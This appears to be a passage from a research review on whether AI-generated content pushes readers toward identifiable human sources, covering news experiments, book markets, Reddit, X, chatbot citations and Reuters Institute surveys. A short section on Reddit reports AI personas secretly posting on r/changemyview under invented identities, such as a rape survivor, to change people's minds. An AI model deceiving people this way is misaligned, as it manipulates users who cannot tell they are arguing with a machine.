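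Participants could also spend a token to see an article's source, shown as a news organisation's logo and a headline. They thought tokens were scarce, although the supply was unlimited. They checked sources least often when there was no notice and most often after a detailed one. This is one of the few signs in these experiments that thinking about AI makes people check where a text came from. In interviews, though, participants gave interest in the topic as their main reason for checking, ahead of trust.

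### When readers hear that the news is unreliable

People who lose faith in the news could also read less of it. *It's All Fake News!* (Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from December 2024 that seems to show this. In it, 637 American adults read a short story about a health crisis in the invented town of Greenfield. In different versions, traditional or social media had misinformed the town by accident, deceived it on purpose or reported accurately. A control group read about Greenfield's harvest festival. Everyone then said how often they intended to get news from various sources in the coming week, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days).

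According to the paper's abstract, perceived misinformation lowered intentions to use traditional, social and AI news. The averages for the groups that read about traditional media are less clear.

| Story | Intended use of traditional news | Intended use of AI news |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest festival | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| Media made mistakes | 3.05 | 2.65 |
| Media lied on purpose | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Media reported accurately | 3.50 | 2.57 |

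For traditional news, the effects of the two stories about false reports differed reliably only from those of the story about accurate reports. The falls compared with the harvest festival story were small and could be due to chance. The experiment may therefore mainly show that praising the news makes people want more of it.

In the AI column, intentions to use AI news were lowest among people who had read that traditional media reported accurately. This is a bigger problem for the researchers' suggestion that cynicism about one kind of news spreads to the others, because these people had no new reason to be cynical. Perhaps any story about the news media makes people think of newspapers and television rather than chatbots.

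Stories about social media gave a slightly clearer result. After reading that social media had spread mistakes, people intended to use it less than those who had read about the harvest festival. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers used a lenient correction for the many comparisons they made. None of the stories blamed AI for the false reports, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about synthetic content.

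Choi's (2026) experiment in *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect* is closer to the Munich quiz. Participants saw fabricated celebrity news on social media, as text or video. Those who found it hard to tell whether the news was real became less confident in their own judgement, then found later items less credible and were less inclined to engage with them. The same difficulty had instead led subscribers to return to their newspaper. But Choi's later items were fabricated too, so some of the participants' reluctance was good judgement, and the experiment can't show whether genuine posts would have lost as much credibility and engagement.

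### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears because two of the studies could have missed a gain as small as the one at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. That gain was 2.5%, and the researchers needed thousands of readers and weeks of data on their earlier visits to detect it. The British experiment could have missed a 10% change in newsletter sign-ups. Rasul and colleagues had about 90 people per group and, by a rough calculation, could easily have missed a 5% change in intended news use.

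The rest probably depends on what readers suspect and which sources they can turn to. The Munich quiz made readers doubt pictures in general, and they were one click away from an outlet they already paid for. In the variance model, a careful newspaper gains in exactly this situation. Participants in the British and Dutch studies had reason to suspect the outlet in front of them, so the doubt counted against it. Rasul and colleagues asked about whole categories of news, such as television or TikTok, and gave participants no trusted outlet to turn to.

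Much everyday reading resembles the last case more than the first. Capozza and colleagues cite smartphone data from the 2024 American election, in which news apps accounted for less than 1% of people's exposure to news content, and social media accounted for more than 30 times as much as the apps. Someone who becomes suspicious while scrolling a feed has to leave it to reach a trusted newspaper, and the Munich experiment gives little reason to expect people without a subscription to do so.

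Behaviour may also be harder to change than opinion. In earlier work that LeeYouk reviews, labels that only identified a post as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it, although they reduced belief in misleading posts. Rasul and colleagues found that people's earlier news habits predicted their intentions much better than any of the stories did.

### A newspaper's gain and its writers' gain

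In *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*, written for a publishers' trade body, Price (2025) presents the Munich result as good news for "trusted news brands". That description is accurate but narrower than the claim that audiences want identifiable people. The quiz included nothing about journalists, and the researchers did not vary bylines, so readers may have come back for the newspaper or for its writers.

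The data can't rule out a gain for individuals either, because the researchers tracked only the newspaper's own pages. The records don't show whether the same readers also opened more podcasts and personal newsletters that week, or more anonymous forums. Capozza and colleagues note that a growing share of people get news from individual personalities, but that trend spans several years and has many possible causes besides AI.

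If thinking about fakes makes readers want an individual to be responsible for what they read, the extra visits should have gone disproportionately to signed reports rather than unsigned agency copy. The newspaper could check this with records it already has. The slides break visits down by subject but not by author. They show most of the gain in politics and economics and none in sport.

The British experiment varied whether a person was named, although it had another purpose. The credit under the real photograph read "EPA-EFE/Caroline Brehman", which identified the agency and the photographer. With the credit, 39.3% of participants asked for the newsletter, compared with 36.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 43% of the people who saw the photograph with the credit still said that AI had made it.

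## What readers do in book markets, forums and chatbots

In all these experiments, researchers decided what readers saw and when to prompt them to think about AI. People who shop on Amazon or scroll through Reddit get no such prompt, so their behaviour can show whether readers look for an identifiable author on their own.

### Complaints in Amazon reviews

Dibia looked for unprompted suspicion of AI authorship in reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers from eight categories, collected over about a week in early 2026. In 38 (4.4%) of the 863 reviews with three stars or fewer, readers seemed to allege that AI had written the book. An AI model scored the reviews, and on closer reading two of the 38 contained no such allegation.

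Accusations were most common in critical reviews of books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 (35.1%) contained one. Those 13 reviews were of only three titles. No other category went above 6%. The table shows the main reason for each of the 36 real accusations.

| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
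| Visible AI output, such as generated pictures | 4 |
| An author the reviewer could not verify | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Very few reviewers started by asking who the author was. One who did, the buyer of a herbal guide, also complained that its photographs showed the wrong plants.

A famous author's name did not prevent suspicion either. Two of the 19 critical reviews of Martha Stewart's gardening handbook alleged AI involvement. One of those reviewers had read many of her earlier books and thought this one didn't sound like her. Readers know who Stewart is, but they can't tell from her name on the cover whether she wrote the text herself.

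Self-published books attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers, with average scores of 1.80 and 1.15 on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers may be less suspicious of a book when they know its publisher, which would fit the prediction that trust moves to institutions. Or they may have noticed that self-published books contain more AI text. The comparison covers only 15 self-published books and 52 others.

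Some accusations were certainly wrong, since two reviewers blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Readers also seem more likely to blame AI when they are already thinking about it. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about history, gardening or self-help. "AI-generated" has partly become another way of calling a book bad. A reviewer of one security guide couldn't decide whether the text was AI-made, badly edited or written by someone working in a second language.

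Suspicion of AI authorship had no visible effect on sales rank. The 20 books accused at least once had a median category rank of 5.5, slightly better than the 7.0 for the other 51, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The book accused most often, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars across about 4,600 reviews, although half of its 18 critical reviews in the sample said AI had written it.

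This result is weaker than it looks because the sample included only bestsellers, which leaves out any book that suspicion kept from selling well. Dibia also used the reviews that Amazon ranked as most helpful and collected extra one-star reviews, so the 4.4% describes the most prominent criticism rather than readers in general. Someone who doesn't buy a book out of suspicion is also unlikely to review it.

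### Sales of undisclosed AI fiction

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied purchases directly. They took a random sample of genre fiction self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with almost no sales activity. They ran the full text of 14,419 e-books through Pangram, an AI detector, and matched the results with daily sales records from a large publisher. They classed a book's AI text as "substantial" if the detector flagged more than 25% of its passages. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text.

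| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of early sales | Share of the top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

Counting pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales, an average book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. Readers may have sampled a few pages, disliked them and decided not to buy. But the books may also have had less advertising, or authors with fewer existing fans, and the sales records can't show which. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel, who detected AI from short previews and also found lower ratings and weaker sales.

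AI books reached the top ranks despite their weaker average. Their share of sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then, they made up 31% of new arrivals among the 25 best-ranked sampled titles in each genre. These shares exclude books published before 2023, so AI books' share of all fiction sales would be lower. The most successful AI book earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year.

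Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, may have helped books with substantial AI text compete. In genres with more titles in the library, books without AI text still had a larger sales share, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Perhaps subscribers check less carefully because a bad choice costs them nothing extra, though these genres also differ in other ways.

Nearly all these books carry an author's name, but the name may not lead to an identifiable person. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly published more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a single year and sold about 50,000 copies. *The Ghost Couple* (2026), a study of the character names that language models tend to choose, lists an Amazon author called Lyra Emberlyn. Like the engineer Laura Bennett, Emberlyn is invented. She has 88 books and an AI-generated biography,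 and two of the models' favourite characters, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, recur throughout one of her series.

Such a pen name could build a following. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that readers who enjoy one book may come back for the next, and an author using AI can supply it sooner. Those readers would be loyal to a pseudonymous source with a long record, as the signalling theory predicts, but the record would be synthetic content. The researchers have no data to test this idea or to show whether disclosing the AI text would have reduced sales.

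There is also no clear sign that readers are switching to human writers. Even among books that sold and contained no AI text, average early revenue fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Increased competition alone could explain the drop. Testing the claim about identifiable authors would mean comparing writers whom readers knew before the flood of AI books with newcomers who had no reputation, and the study does not report that comparison.

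### Suspicion and false accusations in forums

Kahn's impression was that Reddit users increasingly accuse one another of being bots. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, measured suspicion of pictures and videos. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI post pictures and videos, and others say whether they think AI made them. Sometimes the person posting already knows the answer, and a bot reveals it after 12 hours.

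For 285 such items, the community's overall verdict was right 72.3% of the time. The community wrongly called 55 of 166 real items AI-made and missed 24 of 119 AI-made ones. The odds of it calling a real item AI-made rose by about 16% a month over the year. To make the game harder, members may pick real pictures that look fake, so people probably make fewer such mistakes with ordinary posts. But this doesn't readily explain the rise, unless the choices became trickier over time.

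The reasons that members gave are more relevant to the claim. About 70% of the comments that explained a verdict cited something visible or audible, such as odd hands or lighting. Only 4% tried to trace the item to its source, even though the community is devoted to suspicion. The bot's summaries of each discussion mentioned tracing about four times as often, so the few people who tried it had some influence.

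Like the Amazon reviews, some bot accusations may be weak evidence of whether people distrust unknown authors, so a count of them would need careful interpretation. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), some students took the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a put-down of what someone had said rather than a guess about who wrote it.

Accusations of AI use can harm even people whose identity nobody doubts. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) sorted Reddit posts about academic misconduct and found 108 by students who said they had been falsely accused of using AI, usually for a writing assignment. These posts drew 4,893 comments. Another 33 posts came from students who admitted being caught cheating. Some of the students who said they were falsely accused may not be telling the truth, and people with a grievance are more likely to post. But teachers know who their students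 are, and that doesn't tell them whether a student wrote the essay.

AI detectors may add to the problem by mistaking human writing for AI output. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detector flagged posts from autism-centred Reddit communities more often than other posts. The study used an old detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2, and the researchers assumed the writers were autistic without checking. If newer detectors or human readers make the same mistake, a writer with an unusual style would gain little from giving a real name and might need some record showing that they wrote the text.

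### Advice from strangers

Synthetic content could also lead people to stop asking strangers for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no such decline in Reddit communities where people ask for information, compared with other communities. Across 223,775 comments from 149 communities, machine-written comments did not increase faster in the information-seeking communities either, so the result doesn't show that people would keep asking if machines wrote most of the answers. A comparison between communities could also miss a fall in trust across Reddit as a whole.

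Health advice is a harder test, because a bad answer can hurt someone. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested whether people could tell if a doctor or an AI had written a reply. Their participants were 252 British adults from a research panel, so the experiment does not show how forum members behave. Each participant read three replies to questions from the Reddit community r/AskDocs, some by doctors and some by GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The researchers had removed the model's reminders that it was not a doctor.

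On average, participants correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote 2.02 of three replies about back pain, but only 1.42 of three about diabetes, which is about what guessing would give. Neither brief training nor experience of the condition helped. Many participants took warmth as a sign of a human author, and the AI replies about diabetes seemed warm. Each condition had only three questions, so the difference between back pain and diabetes may come from those particular texts.

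Afterwards, 90.5% of participants agreed that it was important for anyone giving health advice online to share relevant personal and reputational details. The same share wanted an AI adviser to declare who had developed it. Just over 60% said it would be helpful to know what other people thought of the advice. But 47.2% said they would be comfortable receiving health advice from AI.

The 90.5% is weaker support for traceable sources than it looks, because participants gave up nothing by agreeing and "relevant details" could mean a medical degree rather than a name. Many of them might be satisfied with r/AskDocs, where moderators check doctors' credentials but the doctors post under usernames. Wanting details also had almost no correlation with trust in AI advice (−0.03), although a correlation is hard to detect when nearly everyone gives the same answer. People may have wanted to know who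 was advising them before AI became a concern.

### When X revealed where accounts were

On 22 November 2025, X began showing the country or region from which each account seems to operate. Many accounts that claimed to be American turned out to be posting from elsewhere. This is the closest ordinary social media has come to an experiment on whether readers care about a false identity.

*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of 4,100 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned American politics in their profiles. X's data contradicted the claimed location in one group and matched it in the other. In the 14 weeks after X revealed their locations, the accounts in the first group posted 13.1% less than they otherwise would have. The fall was much larger for accounts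 in Africa (29.2%) and Asia (24.4%), and close to zero for those in Europe, some of which may belong to Americans who had moved.

Their audiences did not clearly react. The average number of reposts and replies per post fell by an estimated 1.2%, but the margin of error ranges from a 6.7% fall to a 4.6% rise. Replies that pointed out the false location became more common but stayed rare.

Many readers probably never saw an account's country, because X shows it on the profile rather than beside each post, and people can reply or repost without opening the profile. Engagement is also a poor measure of trust, since an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. Moreover, a country doesn't identify the person behind an account. The result mostly supports the part of signalling theory about speakers, who became more careful or gave up once others could check on them.

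Readers do respond to information about a source in other settings. Chuai and colleagues cite one study in which accounts with a strong record of contributions got more up-votes when readers could see who had written something, and another in which labels on state-affiliated media reduced sharing of their news. The first study suggests that a name helps most when readers already associate it with good work.

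### An election site that chatbots read for people

Someone who asks a chatbot a question may never see the source of its answer. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a recent survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some of what they read came from a website run by one man.

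Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior jobs at Google and Zoom, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates from the web for his site, The Ballot Brief. In June 2026, the site's "About" page described it as a nonpartisan project "built for verification" and named nobody. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that The Washington Post asked six companies' chatbots for voter guides for addresses in some 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited The Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

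The site contained many errors. It merged two candidates called Robert Garcia into one and credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the claim about Husted. Meanwhile, Ballotpedia, an established site with about 90 staff, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings.

Chatbots often linked to the site, so their users could have looked it up, but they may seldom do so. The founder of Smarter.Vote, a similar small site, told the Post that AI systems had cited it 1.7 million times, far more than its number of visitors. These are his own figures, and some of the citations may have come from automated tests.

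After the Post showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's rate fell to 4%, while Anthropic's Claude began citing the site more often. Chua (2026) reports in *Where Truth Lies* that Copilot cited the site less after the story was published. The correction happened because reporters traced the site to its owner and confronted him and the companies with the errors; readers played little part. Chua worries that a propagandist now needs only to persuade an AI system, which will then spread the material to readers who don't know its source.

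Chua proposes having software investigate sites as a fact-checker would, looking at how old a site is, who works there and how it handles corrections. That would leave the tracing of sources to the same systems that now hide them. Most of these criteria concern an outlet's practices, so a careful site with unnamed authors might do well on them.

Chatbot users may trust OpenAI or Microsoft, both well-known institutions, to choose sources carefully, so the case doesn't show that they trust anonymous websites. If so, it fits the prediction about known institutions, although the trust is badly placed. The Post tested the chatbots' answers, not what people believed after reading them.

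### What sales and posts cannot separate

Readers don't behave as if they trust only sources traceable to identifiable humans. They buy novels published under untraceable pen names, ask strangers for advice and take election information from chatbots. It is still plausible that readers would prefer an identifiable human but rarely find out when they don't have one.

Sales figures can't show whether readers don't mind AI writing or object to it but fail to notice it. Suppose 100 people are about to buy a novel written by AI. If half of them object to AI but only one in ten of those objectors notices, the book loses five sales. If everyone notices but only five people object, it also loses five. With a clear label, the book would lose another 45 sales in the first case and none in the second.

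None of these data show what readers would have chosen from a neutral list, because the platforms influence what readers see. Amazon decides which books to recommend, X decides which posts to show, and a chatbot selects which sites to read. A book of doubtful authorship may sell well because readers don't mind or because Amazon keeps recommending it, and a high sales rank may then bring more buyers.

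Amazon requires publishers to disclose AI-generated content but, as Dibia notes, doesn't pass the information on to customers. If it started telling customers on a particular date, researchers could settle part of the question by comparing sales before and after, much as Chuai and colleagues did with posts on X. But publishers who lied would escape the label, and the comparison would measure dislike of AI rather than demand for identifiable authors. To measure that demand, Amazon would have to verify some authors' identities, say so on their books' pages and keep everything else about the books the same.

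## What people say in surveys

Sales and clicks show how readers responded to the choices that platforms gave them. In surveys, researchers can ask people directly whom they trust, though people may not act on their answers. The largest regular survey on news is the Digital News Report. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026) presents the main results of the latest edition, which covered 97,520 people, about 2,000 in each of 48 markets. Everyone answered online, so the results slightly overstate online habits. In India and the African countries, respondents were mainly English speakers and tended to be younger and more urban than the population.

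### Trust in news fell more than trust in outlets

In the survey, 37% of people said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the institute began asking in 2015. The figure had been 40% for three years, and it fell significantly in 29 markets. The share of people worried about fake news online rose 4 points to 62%.

This looks like the loss of trust that the first link predicts, but trust in the most widely used outlets held up better. In the five countries where trust in news fell most, it fell far more than trust in any single outlet did. People seem to judge "the news" more harshly than the newspaper or broadcaster they know.

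This only partly fits the prediction about known institutions, because audiences did not move towards the outlets they still trusted. News organisations' own websites and apps now reach 51% of people, down 12 percentage points since 2020, while social media and video networks reach 54%, overtaking them for the first time. By contrast, subscribers in the Munich experiment trusted their newspaper slightly less but visited it more.

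The shift to social media may itself lower overall trust in news, since only 22% of people trust the news they find there. For example, someone who gets 60% of their news from outlets they trust at 50 out of 100, and 40% from feeds they trust at 22, has an average trust of about 39. If the split becomes even, the average falls to 36, even though their trust in each source hasn't changed.

The Reuters Institute thinks this explains part of the decline. It probably doesn't explain much of this year's decline, because the share of people using social media and video networks for news grew by only 3 points. In the example, moving 3% of the person's news to feeds would lower their average by less than a point. The shift to feeds had also been under way for years while trust stayed at 40%.

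### Why the fall can't be pinned on AI

The timing doesn't clearly point to AI as the cause either. In many countries, trust in news fell steeply before the pandemic, when few people had seen AI-generated text. It held steady from 2023 to 2025, as ChatGPT came into mass use. AI-generated content could have had a delayed effect, but that effect can't be separated from the effects of other events in 2026 using a yearly average.

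Falling trust in news may have causes other than AI-generated content. Countries with some of the largest falls, including the Philippines, Thailand, Peru and Poland, had political instability or divisive elections. In the United States, where politicians have attacked the press for years, only 15% of people on the political right trust the news. Trust in governments and other institutions has fallen too. At a launch event covered in the Reuters Institute's *Impartiality and personality are not opposites*, a panellist from the news site Vox offered another explanation, that many newsrooms are out of touch with people outside elite circles.

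The growing worry about fake news is also hard to interpret, because people who worry about what is real online may be thinking of lying politicians rather than AI. Worry rose by at least 4 points in every Western European market, and the institute mentions deepfakes and "AI slop" among the reasons.

Richard Fletcher, a co-author of the report, says in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that separating causes like these requires special kinds of data. Researchers could, for example, survey the same people every year and record how much synthetic content each of them sees. If trust fell mainly among those who saw more of it, AI would be a more likely cause.

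### How far people trust news creators

The survey's questions on news creators come closest to testing trust in identifiable individuals. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) defines creators as individuals or groups who publish mainly on social and video networks and have some impact on public debate. In the week before the survey, 27% of people got news from creators who mainly cover news. The figure rises to 46% when creators who only sometimes discuss news are included.

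Respondents compared creators with "traditional news brands and outlets" on eight qualities. On average, they found creators more entertaining, easier to understand and more relatable, but less trustworthy and less impartial. The lower rating for trustworthiness is evidence against the idea that people turn to individuals because they have stopped believing everyone else.

Audiences usually know who influencers and politicians are, but many still see them as major sources of false or misleading information. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025), online influencers and personalities tied with national politicians as the biggest perceived threat, each chosen by 47% of respondents.

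People who use creators for news think much better of them. Egan's *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?* reports that they rate creators above traditional outlets on all eight qualities, including trustworthiness. In Britain, however, even creators' audiences consider traditional media more trustworthy and more impartial.

In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Nic Newman, who wrote the chapter on creators, suggests one reason is that audiences value creators' personal accountability and independence, and the feeling that "what you see is what you get". This is the survey's best support for the claim about identifiable people, but it is Newman's interpretation. The survey compared creators with traditional outlets on various qualities but can't show which qualities produced the trust. People also choose whom to follow, so creators' audiences would probably rate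 them highly whatever the reason.

In several countries, the reasons for relying on creators have little to do with AI:

- In the United States, 12% of people get most or all of their news from creators. They are three times as likely as the general population to call creators more trustworthy than mainstream media, and distrust of those media is a main reason for their choice.
- In Turkey, the government controls about 90% of the national media, by an estimate from Reporters Without Borders. Many of the most popular creators there are journalists who can no longer work freely for mainstream outlets.
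- In France, Hugo Travers, who explains the news as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28% of people under 35. French people aged 18 to 24 find creators easier to understand than mainstream media, as well as more trustworthy.

"Creator" is also a poor stand-in for "identifiable person". Some respondents mentioned the British group project TLDR News and Hungarian meme and satire accounts. Others mentioned American commentators such as Tucker Carlson and Don Lemon, who became famous as television anchors, so some of their credibility may come from the institutions they left. Traditional outlets also have named journalists, so the comparison was between two kinds of media that both include identifiable people.

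### Most creators' audiences also use traditional news

Few people have replaced news organisations with individuals. Only 13% of all respondents said that news-focused creators meet most or all of their news needs, including 3% who said creators meet all of them. Even that 3% may still sometimes use news organisations, because the question was about needs rather than use.

News creators' audiences use more traditional news than other people do. Egan reports that 60% of them get online news from somewhere other than social media and video networks, compared with 51% of all respondents. *The Guardian*'s website reaches 25% of British people who use news creators and 15% of British people overall. This is probably because people with a strong interest in news use more of every kind. In an American survey by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, 39% of regular users of influencer news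 got their news mainly through social media and 38% mainly through a particular news organisation.

The claim is about a change, but this was the first year that the Digital News Report asked directly how many people use news creators. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans a similar question more than once. According to HispanicAd's *News Influencers Fact Sheet*, a repost of Pew's results, 21% said they regularly get news from influencers on social media, the same share as in 2024. Among people under 30, the share was 38%.

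Payments are stronger evidence of demand than ratings. Across 20 countries where paywalls are fairly common, 17% of people pay for online news, and 56% of those who pay give money to a traditional news organisation. In the United States, 21% of those who pay for news pay an individual, a higher share than average. About 16% of Americans pay for online news, so roughly 3% of Americans pay an individual.

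### Chatbots, a source with no human author

The share of people who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, which would be surprising if audiences were coming to insist on an identifiable human. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports weekly use by 17% of people aged 18 to 24 and 5% of the oldest group. Weekly use did not increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Only 1% of people call chatbots their main source of news.

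Among all respondents, 20% trust news from chatbots. The figure is 44% among people who use chatbots for news and 17% among those who don't. Non-users make up about nine-tenths of the sample, so the overall figure mostly reflects their views.

People who use news creators trust them far more than other people do, and the same is true of people who use chatbots. The chatbot gap weakens Newman's explanation, because no person writes a chatbot's answers. Familiarity could explain both gaps, or people may use what they already trust. However, chatbots often draw on and link to journalists' work, so some trust in their answers may be trust in the outlets they cite.

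A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news.

### How many chatbot users follow the links

Press reports of the survey give very different figures for how often people click through from a chatbot's answer to the original source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives 4%. The European Federation of Journalists' summary, *2026 Digital News Report*, gives 42% for people whose primary news source is a chatbot.

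The 42% and the 4% both refer to people who say they "always or often" click through. The 42% is a share of everyone who uses chatbots for news, a much larger group than the 1% whose main source is a chatbot. The 4% is a share of all respondents in the 27 markets where the institute asked the question. Only 9% of those respondents use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is about 4%, so the two figures agree.

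| Route to the news | Always or often click through, among its users | Always or often click through, among all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 44% | 19% |
| AI chatbots | 42% | 4% |
| Social media | 36% | 17% |

Chatbot users say they click through about as often as search engine users do. But chatbot users are unusually keen on news, so the rate may fall if less interested people start using chatbots. People may also overstate how often they click, as Smarter.Vote's low visitor numbers suggest.

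Among chatbot users who click through, 51% want more detail, 44% want to verify the news and 43% want to learn more about the source. People who click through from search engines or social media are less likely to give the last two reasons. Chatbots seem to make some people more curious about where the news came from, as detailed AI notices did in the Dutch experiment. But the survey doesn't show whether they look for an author's name or just the name of a newspaper.

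### Where people would check a suspicious claim

The 2025 survey asked what people usually do to check something important in online news that they suspect is false. *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, a Reuters Institute chapter on the results, notes that over 40% of people worry about what is real online even in countries with widely trusted media, such as Denmark and Germany. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025), Rasmus Nielsen says the central finding across the markets surveyed is the importance of news sources that people personally trust.

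In the Philippines, 40% of people surveyed said they rely on government websites, 37% on news outlets and 10% on AI chatbots, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *More Filipinos now worried about fake news online than ever before*. New England Times reports that 50% of Australians who had received some education about how news works would go to a news source they trust, compared with 36% of those who hadn't. People with this education were also more likely to turn to official websites and fact-checkers.

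In these answers, people favour known institutions over known individuals. Government websites rarely say who wrote a page, so people who use one to check a rumour rely on the office that published it. But a "trusted news source" could be a newsletter writer, so the question doesn't fully separate institutions from individuals.

### Comfort with news made by AI

The clearest stated preference is for human-made news. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States) between 5 June and 15 July 2025. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, gives the share who were comfortable with each way of making news:

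| How the news is made | Comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Entirely by humans | 62% |
| Mostly by humans, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |

The first and last rows differ by 50 points. Even a little help from AI is associated with a 19-point drop, similar to the way mentioning AI lowered ratings in many of the labelling experiments. The preference for human work had grown slightly since the previous year. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, and the institute's June 2026 chapter on chatbots still uses the 2025 report for general figures on AI use.

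The answers show that people prefer human work, but not whether they prefer identifiable authors, because none of the four descriptions mentions a name. Some 38% of respondents did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by people.

People also seem to object to more than errors. YouGov's *Three key findings from the 2025 Digital News Report* gives net scores from 37 markets, calculated as the share of people who expect AI to make news better in some respect minus the share who expect it to make news worse. On balance, people expected AI to make news cheaper to produce (+29) and more up to date (+16), but less accurate (−8) and less trustworthy (−18). The doubts about commitment and authenticity that Schilke and Reimann found may help explain why trustworthiness scored lower than accuracy.

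### Stated preferences and everyday use

In the same six countries, weekly use of AI for news doubled from 3% to 6% while comfort with AI-made news fell slightly. Everyone could still be acting on their stated preferences. If 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, the 6% who use AI for news each week could all come from that group.

The mismatch between use and trust is clearer for social media. Social media and video networks are the main source of news for 30% of people, but only 22% trust the news they find on social media. Unless people trust video networks much more, at least 8% must rely mainly on a source they don't say they trust. The Reuters Institute concludes that "convenience appears to trump concern". Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there while doing something else, so they may never choose a source.

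General questions can also make people sound stricter than they are, as they did in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues. A respondent who rejects "news made entirely by AI" may be thinking of an invented story about a war, and might not mind an automated football report.

Polls by marketing firms deserve much less weight than these surveys. A firm that sells influencer campaigns profits if its clients believe audiences want real people, and it can choose which results to publish. Such polls often don't explain how the firm found its respondents, or they omit the exact questions. Without the questions, readers can't tell whether "trust" meant believing a news report or liking a product recommendation.

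In the 2026 Digital News Report, respondents as a whole rated news creators as less trustworthy than traditional outlets, although people who already use news creators trust them more. eMarketer's article about the report, *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*, omitted this distinction and told marketers that users naturally trust individual personalities over institutional brands.

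## Platforms and newsrooms that ask for proof of a person

Some platforms and newsrooms have begun checking whether a person is behind an account or article. They have their own reasons, such as protecting advertising income, so a new check is not evidence that audiences wanted one. Reddit is the most instructive case because it wants to confirm that users are human while letting them stay pseudonymous.

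### Reddit's checks

In 2025, Reddit users learned that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI personas on r/changemyview, a forum where people award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critical article from a little-known site, reports that the personas posted 1,783 comments over about four months and won 137 deltas. One persona claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people they argued with reportedly did not notice that the personas were AI.

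Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users that the company would need to know whether they were human. But he added, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, that "we never want to know your name or who you are".

Reddit gave details on 25 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a site that covers the advertising industry, bots that follow Reddit's rules now get an "App" label. Other accounts that behave like software, for instance by posting very fast, may have to confirm that a person is behind them or face restrictions. Reddit described these checks as rare and said it was still removing about 100,000 bot accounts a day.

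Reddit also wants to use its users' suspicions, including comments that accuse an account of being a bot. The accusations Kahn noticed could therefore help trigger a check. They may often be wrong, since members of r/RealOrAI mistook a third of real pictures and videos for AI-made.

The company described three ways to confirm that a user is human:

| Method | What it shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
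| A passkey, which a person unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a touch | Somebody was probably present at the device | One person can pass for many accounts |
| An outside biometric service, such as World ID | The user is a distinct individual | Users have to accept a scan |
| An outside check of a government document | Who the user is, but only to the checking service | Reddit calls it the "least private" option and plans to use it only where the law requires |

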